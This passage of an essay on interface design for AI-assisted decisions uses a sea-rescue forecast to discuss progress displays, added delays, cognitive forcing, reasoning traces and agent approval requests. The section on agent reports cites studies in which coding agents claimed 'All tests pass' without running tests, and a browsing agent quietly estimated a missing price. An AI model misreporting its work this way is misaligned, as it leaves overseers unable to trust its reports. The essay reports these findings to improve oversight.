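Harrison and colleagues suggest understating progress at first so that the bar can accelerate later. This would be a serious mistake in a rescue. In one of the two patterns that felt fastest, the bar shows the eighth power of a number that grows from 0.5 to 1 as the work proceeds. With 600 of 1,000 tracks finished at minute 6 (the rescue numbers are still illustrative), that number is 0.8 and the bar shows 0.8⁸, or 17%. A coordinator who assumed steady progress would expect to wait another 30 minutes, when the run has only 4 left. Harrison and colleagues also suggest running the slow and unpredictable stages first, which improves the experience without misstating anything. For the simulation, that means fetching the wind data before starting the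 tracks.

The remaining time is easy to estimate for a simulation that finishes tracks at a steady rate. If 600 tracks finish in 6 minutes, the remaining 400 should take about 4 minutes. Language models and agents are harder to predict, so the designer needs a record of past waits. If 50 of 100 similar requests finished within 20 seconds, 90 within a minute and 95 within two minutes, the screen can initially show "usually about 20 seconds, sometimes over a minute".

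If nothing has arrived after a minute, that estimate no longer applies. Only the slowest ten requests lasted this long, and half of those took at least another minute. The expected remaining wait has grown, so a countdown that stops at "1 second left" would be badly wrong. The software should recalculate from those ten requests and show the new estimate.

Unpredictable waits also make it hard for people to decide what to do in the meantime. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who used AI agents daily. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Most had tried watching the agent, which felt like wasted time. Nearly all had tried switching to other work, which often held their attention for longer than they intended. One participant often missed the moment an agent finished even while watching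 for it.

Pu and colleagues then built a side panel where users could work on the same task while the main agent ran. In a 16-person test, participants switched away less and felt less distracted, but reported a higher mental workload. A coordinator already has plenty to do during a wait, so a clear signal when the result arrives or changes enough to matter would probably help more than another panel.

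### Whether to add a delay

If people judge answers by their timing, a designer could adjust the timing to win their trust. Tan and colleagues call response time "a tunable design variable" and suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some answers down. In *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, an article for his university, Maastricht, Efendić proposes that managers calibrate response times so that staff trust algorithmic predictions more.

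There is a reasonable argument for this when people reject too much good advice. In the training exercises described earlier, a coordinator who always ignored the AI would gain ten percentage points in accuracy by always following it instead, whatever their reason for switching.

But a delay added for effect is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it can't help people tell which it is. At best, it makes them follow more of both kinds of advice, as interface B did in those exercises. Tan and colleagues also warn that people who know less about a subject may be more likely to trust slow answers too much. They discuss faking hesitation to suggest reasoning, which another researcher has called "performative deliberation", as a form of deceptive design.

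The two proposals also conflict, because the football experiments support making an algorithm look fast and the chatbot experiment supports making it look slow. To manipulate users successfully, a designer would have to know which effect applied to them. Chen and colleagues found no detectable increase in votes for answers with longer waits, and conclude that their results do not support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful.

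A rescue service should not delay answers to make them look carefully considered, because in an emergency the delay itself does harm. If each minute lowers the person's chance of survival by 0.01, waiting nine seconds for an answer instead of two lowers it by about 0.0012. That is more than the 0.0009 that the coordinator could gain by removing all the sampling uncertainty in the forecast.

Some deliberate delays are easier to defend. *Slower by Design*, a blog post, says the bank Wells Fargo slowed down its app's eye scanner because customers didn't realise the scan had worked. That delay at least gave customers a true impression, though a "scan complete" message could have done the same. A pause can also give people time to form their own view. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that making people stop and deliberate before a final decision helped reduce over-reliance. Unlike a fake "thinking"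 message, such a pause doesn't depend on a false belief about what the computer is doing. Designers can test any delay by asking whether it would still work if users knew the reason for it.

### Rules for waits, stalls, stored answers and reduced service

For a predictable wait, the interface should acknowledge the request at once and state what will be ready by the next deadline. The finishing time alone is less useful, because the coordinator has to choose an area before the simulation ends:

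> The forecast is running. About 600 of 1,000 tracks will be ready when you choose an area at minute 6. The full run ends at minute 10.

Response times should also be consistent where possible. Tan and colleagues cite research in which unexpectedly fast or slow answers reduced users' confidence. When a run takes longer than usual for a good reason, such as a restart with new wind data, the screen should show that reason, or the coordinator may suspect a fault.

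A stalled computation needs to look different from a slow one. A spinning icon is a poor indicator because it can keep spinning after the simulation has crashed. The indicator should move only when the program finishes some work. At 100 tracks a minute, a new track arrives every 0.6 seconds on average, so ten seconds without one is suspicious. The designer can set the limit for an alert from past runs, choosing a gap that almost never occurs when the system is working. The alert should keep the last good result on screen and offer a next step:

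> No new tracks for 15 seconds. Last result: 58% north, from 420 tracks. You can use this result or restart the run.

A simulation that counts tracks in the order they started, to prevent bias, may appear to have crashed when a single stuck track keeps hundreds of finished ones from being counted. The software should monitor the finished tracks as well as the displayed count, so that it can report a stuck track instead of a crash.

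With a cached answer, the age of the information matters more than how quickly it appears. compar:IA discarded cached answers 48 hours after someone last asked the question, which is far too long for a drift forecast. A rescue system should stop using a cached forecast as soon as the wind data or the person's last known position changes. Until then, the coordinator should see the forecast immediately, labelled "computed at 06:10 from the 06:00 wind forecast".

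For long explanations that nobody needs urgently, Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether replaying stored text at a readable pace helps users or only raises their opinion of the answer. Until someone has shown that it helps, it is safer to show the full text at once, label it as stored and divide it into short sections. If a service replays text gradually, it should include a button that shows the rest immediately.

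Service can also degrade without stopping. Suppose the simulation runs at half speed, so that only 300 tracks are ready at minute 6. If 58% of them end in the north, the ordinary 95% interval is 52–64%, compared with 54–62% for 600 tracks. The coordinator can still act on that, and the message should make this clear:

> The system is running at half speed, so you will have about 300 tracks at minute 6 instead of 600. This is unlikely to change which area to search first.

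The designer should include the last sentence only if the software has checked it for the current result.

A service under heavy load may instead switch to a smaller language model, which could well respond faster. Users might then mistake a drop in quality for an improvement because the answers arrive sooner. The interface should show that the model has changed and what that affects, for example "backup model: survival estimates may be less accurate". The smaller model also needs its own calibration check.

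## Asking for the user's own judgement before showing advice

A drift forecast takes minutes, and the coordinator could spend part of that time deciding where they would search without it. This is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual decision with a step that makes the person think. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

An interface can show advice immediately, after a fixed pause, or when the user asks for it. It can also make the user commit to an answer first, then show the advice and let them change it. In one variant, the advice appears only if it conflicts with the user's answer.

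### What a first judgement adds

In the hypothetical training exercises described earlier, when the coordinator's first answer matches the AI's, that answer is right in 56 of 62 cases (90%). When they disagree, the AI is right in only 24 of 38 (63%). So if a coordinator has already chosen the south and the forecast favours the north, they know the case deserves a second look. If they see the forecast first, they may choose the north because of it, and their agreement is then no evidence that the forecast is right.

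Comparing the user's judgement with the system's advice is less useful when both can be wrong for the same reason. If the coordinator and the simulation rely on the same outdated wind forecast, both will often be wrong in the same way.

A first answer can also mislead through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer comes first. Users can anchor on advice that appears at once and rely on it too much, or anchor on their own answer and rely on the advice too little. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts who had made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved their estimate.

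### The original experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing as a way to design AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, answer alone, or wait 30 seconds, during which they were told that the AI was processing the image.

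When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The three forcing designs together raised this to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference (57%, compared with 56% for immediate advice).

These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right, since accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong but hardly changed overall. With effects of that size, the gains and losses would cancel out for an AI that was right 79% of the time, and forcing would lower overall accuracy with a more accurate AI. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a design that helps with one system could do harm with another.

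Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a pause or a button.

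### Advice on request or after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these designs separately. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people could request the advice, and did so in 27% of cases. They followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. But they did slightly worse on the cases where the AI was right, because they often didn't see its answer. In another experiment, the AI's verdict was always visible and people could request a similarity score. Those who requested the score followed the verdict less, even when it was right, which suggests they already doubted it.

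In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the advice was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right. They were more confident when rejecting wrong advice than when accepting right advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that separating advice from the first judgement can reduce over-reliance, but that people then reject correct advice more often.

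The size of that drawback depends on which cases one counts. Advice shown only after a disagreement appears mostly in difficult cases, so people will naturally reject a larger share of it than of advice that is always on screen. As a share of all decisions, rejections of correct advice fell from 5.6% with immediate advice to 4.0% with advice shown only after a disagreement. Final answers that matched a wrong AI verdict rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to look again. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from accuracy with immediate advice.

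### How people revise a first answer

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely moved when the answer appeared (from 3.66 out of 5 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

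This may not apply to other kinds of problem. In a separate experiment with verbal logic questions, people who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer.

The puzzle study also shows how strongly people can hold on to a first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students adopted its answer 82% of the time, and the most confident only 36%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, so a difference in accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

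Giving an answer first doesn't always protect people from bad advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. For each question, participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong ones. Their accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

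Of the six kinds of support, showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy, while questions that prompted reflection did not. Only 18 participants used each kind, and the paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations helped.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated how people respond to disagreement across ten datasets, including some on medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The table compares their estimates with those from the two studies above that allow the same calculation.

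| Source | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, diabetes | 42% | 54% |
| Kokje and colleagues, last experiment | 59% | 84% |

The tasks and the AI systems differed, so the table doesn't rank the designs. But in every row, people missed at least two-fifths of their chances to correct a mistake.

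Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In a simulation using existing data, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice. However, 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person, who rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. A rescue service could use this method only if another coordinator was free.

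### Direct comparisons of the order

The puzzle and diabetes studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they show how people revise their answers but not whether answering first helps. Experiments that compared the two orders had conflicting results.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first guess. People who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, while those who first had the option of answering alone got 66.7% right. The second group also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often, perhaps because they realised from their first attempt that they needed help. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance.

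*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that found no such benefit. Their diagnoses were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% accurate when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice.

A short delay before showing advice might help even if users don't have to record their own answer first. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 operators looked for targets from a simulated drone in poor light. A coloured marker showed an assistant's verdict either instantly or after roughly a second. When the advice was misleading, operators were right 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one. The researchers suggest that the delay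 gave people time to form their own impression.

However, the slow assistant was also more accurate (90%, compared with 78%), which could have changed how operators treated its advice. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of speed. Baker and colleagues also report that, under misleading advice, simulated groups of eight reached 74.1% with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. They formed these groups by combining the recorded answers of operators who had worked alone.

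### Using the wait in the rescue

The evidence doesn't justify making the coordinator wait just so that they can answer first. But the simulation is slow anyway, so a first judgement could cost no time. In the earlier illustrative timetable, the coordinator doesn't need the north-south split before the launch at minute 4, so the interface could work as follows:

1. At minute 0, show the age of the wind data, the last known position and any ships nearby, but not the split.
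2. At minute 2, after any radio call, ask "Which area would you search first?" Offer north, south and "can't tell", with space for a brief reason.
3. At minute 4, show the forecast beside the coordinator's answer, even if they haven't given one.
4. Leave the choice open until minute 6, when the routes divide.

A button should reveal the forecast at any time, because the coordinator may need it sooner. If the two judgements conflict, the screen could read:

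> You leaned SOUTH because a fishing boat reported a strong current. The forecast favours NORTH (58% of 400 tracks), but it does not include that current.

The coordinator can now check something specific, which is more useful than knowing only that the forecast disagrees. Coordinators need the "can't tell" option because a forced guess, made without evidence, could anchor their later judgement. Evaluators can also use the saved answers to calculate how often coordinators switch to right advice and how often they keep their own right answers.

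*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or strengthen a wrong first impression. The same doubt applies to the rescue, and nobody has tested this design with coordinators.

Studies of pilots deciding where to divert a flight support showing the inputs before the recommendation. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) concludes that AI should help with the steps leading up to the decision and introduce recommendations only towards the end. In experiments with lay users, Zhang also found that they were especially likely to over-rely on recommendations when decisions were difficult.

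### When to show advice at once

In an emergency, the interface should not hold back advice that is ready and needed now. In the earlier illustrative example, each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.01, and searching the right area first raises it by 0.40. A question that takes 15 seconds to answer therefore lowers the chance of survival by 0.0025. To make up for this, the question would have to make the coordinator at least 0.6 percentage points more likely to choose the right area. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Kokje and colleagues found a reliable overall gain.

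Routine cases don't justify the extra effort either. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, partly because users may resist a system that always requires it. The rescue system could ask for a first judgement only when the wind data is old. A close forecast shouldn't trigger the question, because coordinators would soon learn that being asked means the tracks are evenly split.

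Users who are much less accurate than the system gain little from comparing their answers with its advice. If a trainee guesses at random between north and south, an AI that is right 80% of the time is just as likely to be right when they disagree as when they agree. The trainee therefore learns nothing from a disagreement, and answering first only gives them a reason to reject good advice. Kokje and colleagues similarly warn that when an algorithm is far more accurate than its users, rejecting right advice is a bigger concern than accepting wrong advice.

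## Showing the steps of reasoning models and agents

A coordinator who disagrees with the system's advice needs to see what the advice is based on. For a drift simulation, the interface can show the inputs and the number of tracks. Language models produce far more material. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, often pages of it. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by running searches, sending messages and using other software, and they can work for minutes or hours. In the rescue, an agent might collect weather reports, contact ships, start the drift simulation and draft a search plan.

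### What an interface can show

An interface can show a model's raw reasoning text, which is everything the model generates before its answer, or a shorter summary, sometimes written by a second model. For an agent, it can show a plan of the steps the agent intends to take. Users can edit this plan before the work starts with the agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). The interface can also list completed actions, using a log in which the surrounding software records each search, message or command. Finally, it can show the sources the agent has found and its provisional conclusion, the answer it would give if it had to stop now.

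A model's provisional conclusion may resemble a partial result such as "58% north after 100 tracks", but the conclusion has no error bound because a half-written answer is not a random sample. Longer reasoning does not necessarily bring the conclusion closer to the truth.

Reasoning text may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026) that training typically rewards a model for correct final answers, whether or not the text before them is sound. The text can therefore improve the answer without describing how the model produced it. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also trained it further to stop mixing English and Chinese, which partly explains why its traces read well.

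*Position* argues for one side of an unresolved dispute, and other researchers hope that reasoning text will let users see how a model works. But the paper's argument doesn't extend to an agent's use of tools, which has a meaning outside the model. For example, whether a message to a ship was sent doesn't depend on what the model wrote about it.

### Whether reasoning text helps people spot errors

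Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning text on people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly.

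| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The results support this only for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than 4 percentage points. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

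Participants judged fewer answers correctly when they found the full reasoning text helpful (55.8%) than when they did not (66.7%). In 56.5% of cases, they said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the text unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

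In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with step-by-step rationales, some of which contained a deliberate error. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The closing sentence made a larger difference. People accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed hesitation.

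The paper's example of a flawed rationale puts Miami in California but still ends with the correct answer, that the city is not on the West Coast. People were right to accept that answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether rationales help them catch wrong answers. The timing of the rationale, whether at once, after a delay or on request, made no reliable difference, which suggests that designers can hide it behind a button without losing much.

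Some participants said they valued seeing the AI correct itself, but the experiment did not test this. A model can write "wait, let me check that" without checking anything. A step such as "Changed the wind to westerly after the ferry's report" is more useful because the coordinator can open the report.

### Showing the workflow behind an answer

Breaking an answer into parts should make it easier to check. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 233 people, who judged ten factual claims using documents from Wikipedia. An AI had split each claim into three smaller ones, checked those, and combined the results. It was right about seven of the ten. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The table averages the results for individual claims.

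| What participants saw or did | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw its three steps and their results | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Also checked each step themselves first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Also rated how useful each document was | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Seeing the steps made people worse at resisting wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with their correct initial answer, people who saw the steps kept that answer 47% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only the verdict. Checking each step first removed this harm, but people then did worse when the AI was right. He and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step workflow can help when advice is misleading, but the study included only three misleading claims. Compared with seeing the verdict alone, the workflow clearly helped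 on one (26% right instead of 9%) and hurt on another (15% instead of 33%).

The half of people who judged the small steps more accurately also did better overall (70%, compared with 58% for the other half), though this may be because they were more careful or more able. Rating the documents added mental effort without improving decisions.

Visible steps can mislead experts too. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, observed 14 practitioners using LinkQ, a system in which a language model writes a database query instead of answering from memory. LinkQ shows the query, a diagram of its structure, and a diagram highlighting the current stage of the work. The researchers warned all the participants that answers could be wrong and put caution icons beside text the model generated.

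Many participants still trusted wrong answers. The stage diagram was participants' favourite feature, and the researchers consider it the most likely cause of the misplaced trust. The diagram shows that the system is searching or writing a query, but not whether the query is correct. Participants who knew databases well tended to believe the answer if the query looked the way they would have written it. When LinkQ wrongly reported no vulnerabilities linked to Google Chrome, one participant reasoned that a well-supported browser "probably doesn't have any". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the displays increased trust.

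Seven of the 14 opened the linked sources, and five cross-checked answers against related facts. Links let users check an answer, but a quotation on screen can persuade people who never open the source. In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, people tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, although quotations were not among the features that predicted a right answer.

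### What agents report about their own work

After a long task, most users read only the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the software's logs from 5,851 programming sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report mentioned about one action in eleven. Any usable report has to leave out most actions, so unsupported claims are the more serious problem. One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had not run any tests.

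Researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. They checked only claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it did. All the sessions involved programming, and other kinds of agents may behave differently.

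Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claimed action to its log entry. A claimed result, such as "the bug is fixed", should link to the action that verified it, and the interface should mark results that no action verified.

Agents also judge their own progress unreliably. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had models label each message in simulated customer-service tasks with the stage the work had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but no more than 12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong labels named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task, once the researchers had removed stray formatting, but only 48% of the time after finishing.

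A progress bar based on these labels could stall halfway with the older models and never reach the end with the newer one. It should instead measure finished work, such as replies received, as the simulation's track count does.

### Why hiding the steps is not the answer

Users can't interrupt or redirect an agent if they don't know what it is doing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, though the full record was on screen. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer.

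The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who missed errors often said the process had seemed reasonable. Some people using the list felt lost without the sequence of steps and went back to the full record.

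The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### A test for each item

A designer can ask whether the user can check each item that might appear on the screen in the time they have, and whether that item would look different if the answer were wrong.

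The second question has an exact form in probability theory. Seeing an item should multiply the odds that the answer is right by

how often the item appears with right answers / how often it appears with wrong answers

Suppose, for illustration, that a system is right 80% of the time and gives a fluent summary with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Reading a fluent summary should then raise the user's confidence in the answer only from 80% to 81%, however convincing the summary seems.

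Suppose a ship's wind report matches the forecast in 90% of cases where the advice is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong. A match triples the odds that the advice is right, raising the probability from 80% to 92%. A mismatch, which occurs in 10% of the cases where the advice is right and 70% of those where it is wrong, lowers the probability to 36%. The screen should show the report because the coordinator should act differently depending on whether it matches.

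Here is the test applied to a draft screen at minute 5 of the rescue, a minute before the routes divide.

| Item on the draft screen | Can the coordinator check it in time? | Would it look different if the advice were wrong? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weighing the wind against the current..." | No | No: the model can write this in any case | Remove it |
| A plan with three of four steps ticked | Only by reading the log | Rarely: a bad forecast goes through the same steps | Move it behind a button |
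| "500 of 1,000 tracks finished" | Yes: the software counts them | No, if the wind is wrong | Keep it as a measure of progress |
| "Wind data verified" | Not without a link | No: the agent may not have checked | Replace it with the readings |
| The forecast wind beside a ferry's report | Yes: open the message or call the ferry | Often: a wrong wind forecast may not match the report | Put it near the top |
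| "Assumes the person has a lifejacket" | Yes: ask whoever raised the alarm | Yes, if the answer is no | Keep it, with a way to change it |

The revised screen could read:

> NORTH: 58%, based on 500 of 1,000 tracks. Choose an area by minute 6.
>
> CHECK THE WIND: this forecast uses a south-westerly from 06:00, but a ferry reported a westerly at 12:03. [Open message]
>
> Assumed: the person has a lifejacket. [Change]
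>
> No report found of the current near the southern area.

The last line is there because people in the second browsing study valued seeing what the agent had looked for and not found. It also makes the list look less complete, which may limit the false confidence that appeared in the third study.

### Approval requests and interruptions

Some actions are over before anyone can stop them. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) points out that agents may carry out steps in fractions of a second or run several at once. If an action is hard to undo, the agent should therefore ask first. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant proposes a calendar entry, states the exact times, and adds that it has not changed anything yet. Users of the browsing agent also wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. A request in the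 rescue could combine these features:

> Ask the fishing boat to leave its course and search the southern area? It is 15 minutes away. No message has gone out yet.
>
> [Send] [Edit] [Ask only for a wind report] [Don't send]

If the agent asked for approval often, people would soon check its requests less carefully. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that people often checked intermediate results early in a session but less in the second half, though their trust had also risen by then. Those who were tired, short of time or convinced that a change was low-risk often accepted it without checking. The agent should therefore look up tide tables without asking and request approval only for actions like diverting a boat. It can also group its less urgent questions, as some users of the browsing agent requested.

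A coordinator who returns from another call needs to catch up quickly. Users of the browsing agent found its full record repetitive and hard to return to, and some asked to see how a revised plan differed from the previous one. The screen should therefore first show what has changed since the coordinator last looked, then any choices the agent made without asking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find such choices, including assumptions that fill gaps in the instructions and departures from what the user asked for. The screen should also show the evidence for each choice and a button to rerun the work from that point, so that correcting the lifejacket assumption doesn't mean contacting every ship again.

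## Giving users control without exposing algorithm parameters

The [Change] button beside "the person has a lifejacket" is a small example of an abstraction layer, a set of controls in the user's terms that the software translates into algorithm parameters. A drift simulation needs a number for how fast the wind pushes a floating person. The coordinator has no reason to know that number, but they can ask whoever raised the alarm whether the person has a lifejacket, and the software can use the answer to look up the number.

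### Choosing what users can change

A designer can build the layer in five steps:

1. List every parameter, including those that nobody has touched since the first version.
2. Rerun past cases with each parameter at the low and high ends of its sensible range, and count how often the recommended decision changes. Try pairs as well, because some parameters matter only together. For example, a lifejacket may make little difference in light wind.
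3. Turn each parameter that matters into a fact the user may know or a consequence they care about.
4. Fix the other parameters, or move them to a screen for engineers.
5. Let users see how the software translated each choice, and save the translation with the result.

For the drift simulation, the outcome might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Parameter | Does it change the search area? | What the coordinator sees |
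|---|---|---|
| Wind data | Often | "Wind: 06:00 forecast or ferry's report" |
| Speed at which wind pushes the person | Sometimes | "Lifejacket: yes, no or unknown" |
| Spread of starting positions | Sometimes | "Last seen: exact spot, within 1 km or within 5 km" |
| Number of tracks | Rarely after the first few hundred | A progress count, with nothing to set |
| Time step of the calculation | No | Nothing |
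| Seed for the random numbers | Only in near-ties | Nothing, but the software records it |

The three remaining controls all describe the world outside the computer, where the coordinator may have information the software lacks. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy can help with wording these controls because it links each piece of equipment to its purpose. When a result looks odd, such as when a coordinator selects "no lifejacket" and the forecast barely moves, the coordinator can use the fifth step to check whether the software applied the change.

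### Turning a threshold into a choice about time

Some parameters represent a trade-off instead of a fact. Suppose a boat has capsized and a drone has photographed the sea. A detector searches 2,000 image tiles, ten of which each show a different person. It gives every tile a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Someone then spends 15 seconds checking each alert. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

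| Threshold | People found | False alerts | Alerts to check | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 | 20 | 27 | About 7 minutes |
| 0.2 | 9 of 10 | 120 | 129 | About 32 minutes |

A slider marked "threshold" would be a poor control. It doesn't show what the coordinator gains or loses, and they could easily read 0.5 as "at least 50% likely to be a person", when only 7 of the 27 alerts are real. The control should offer the consequences:

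> QUICK CHECK: about 7 minutes, finds about 7 in 10 people
>
> THOROUGH CHECK: about 32 minutes, finds about 9 in 10 people

A preset is a named bundle of settings that can change several parameters at once, such as the threshold and the overlap between tiles. Its name should describe a consequence or a situation, since a label such as "balanced" leaves the user to guess what the software is balancing.

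The coordinator doesn't have to choose in advance here, because both checks include the same 27 highest-scoring alerts. The software can sort the alerts by score and let the checker start at the top. After 7 minutes, the screen can show that the next 102 alerts would take about 25 minutes and would probably reveal another 2 in 10 people. The coordinator can then decide whether to continue, just as they would decide whether to wait for more drift tracks. A second checker would halve the time, which no threshold setting can do without missing people.

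### When the share of positives changes

The figures in the table hold only for searches with about the same number of people in the water. The detector finds a share of the tiles that show people (70% or 90%) and raises false alerts on a share of the empty ones (20 of 1,990, or 1%, and 120 of 1,990, or 6%). If those rates stay fixed and the number of people changes, the results change as follows:

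| Tiles showing a person | Quick check | Share of alerts that are real | Thorough check | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 found, 22 minutes | 79% | 90 found, 51 minutes | 44% |
| 10 | 7 found, 7 minutes | 26% | 9 found, 32 minutes | 7% |
| 1 | 70% chance of finding them, 5 minutes | 3% | 90% chance, 30 minutes | Under 1% |

With one person missing, the number of false alerts hardly changes, because almost all the tiles were empty already. But only about 1 in 30 alerts from the quick check is now real. Someone who trained on a simulated ferry disaster, where four in five alerts were real, would be badly prepared for this.

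The control should therefore show "7 in 10 people", never "7 people". The checking time needs no such estimate, because once the detector has run, the software can count the alerts and multiply by 15 seconds. The 7 in 10 figure is less reliable because it comes from only ten tiles. The true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the designer should test the detector on many more tiles. The rates can also change with conditions. Whitecaps in rough weather, for example, might double the false alerts even if the number of people stays the same.

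### Effort settings in language models

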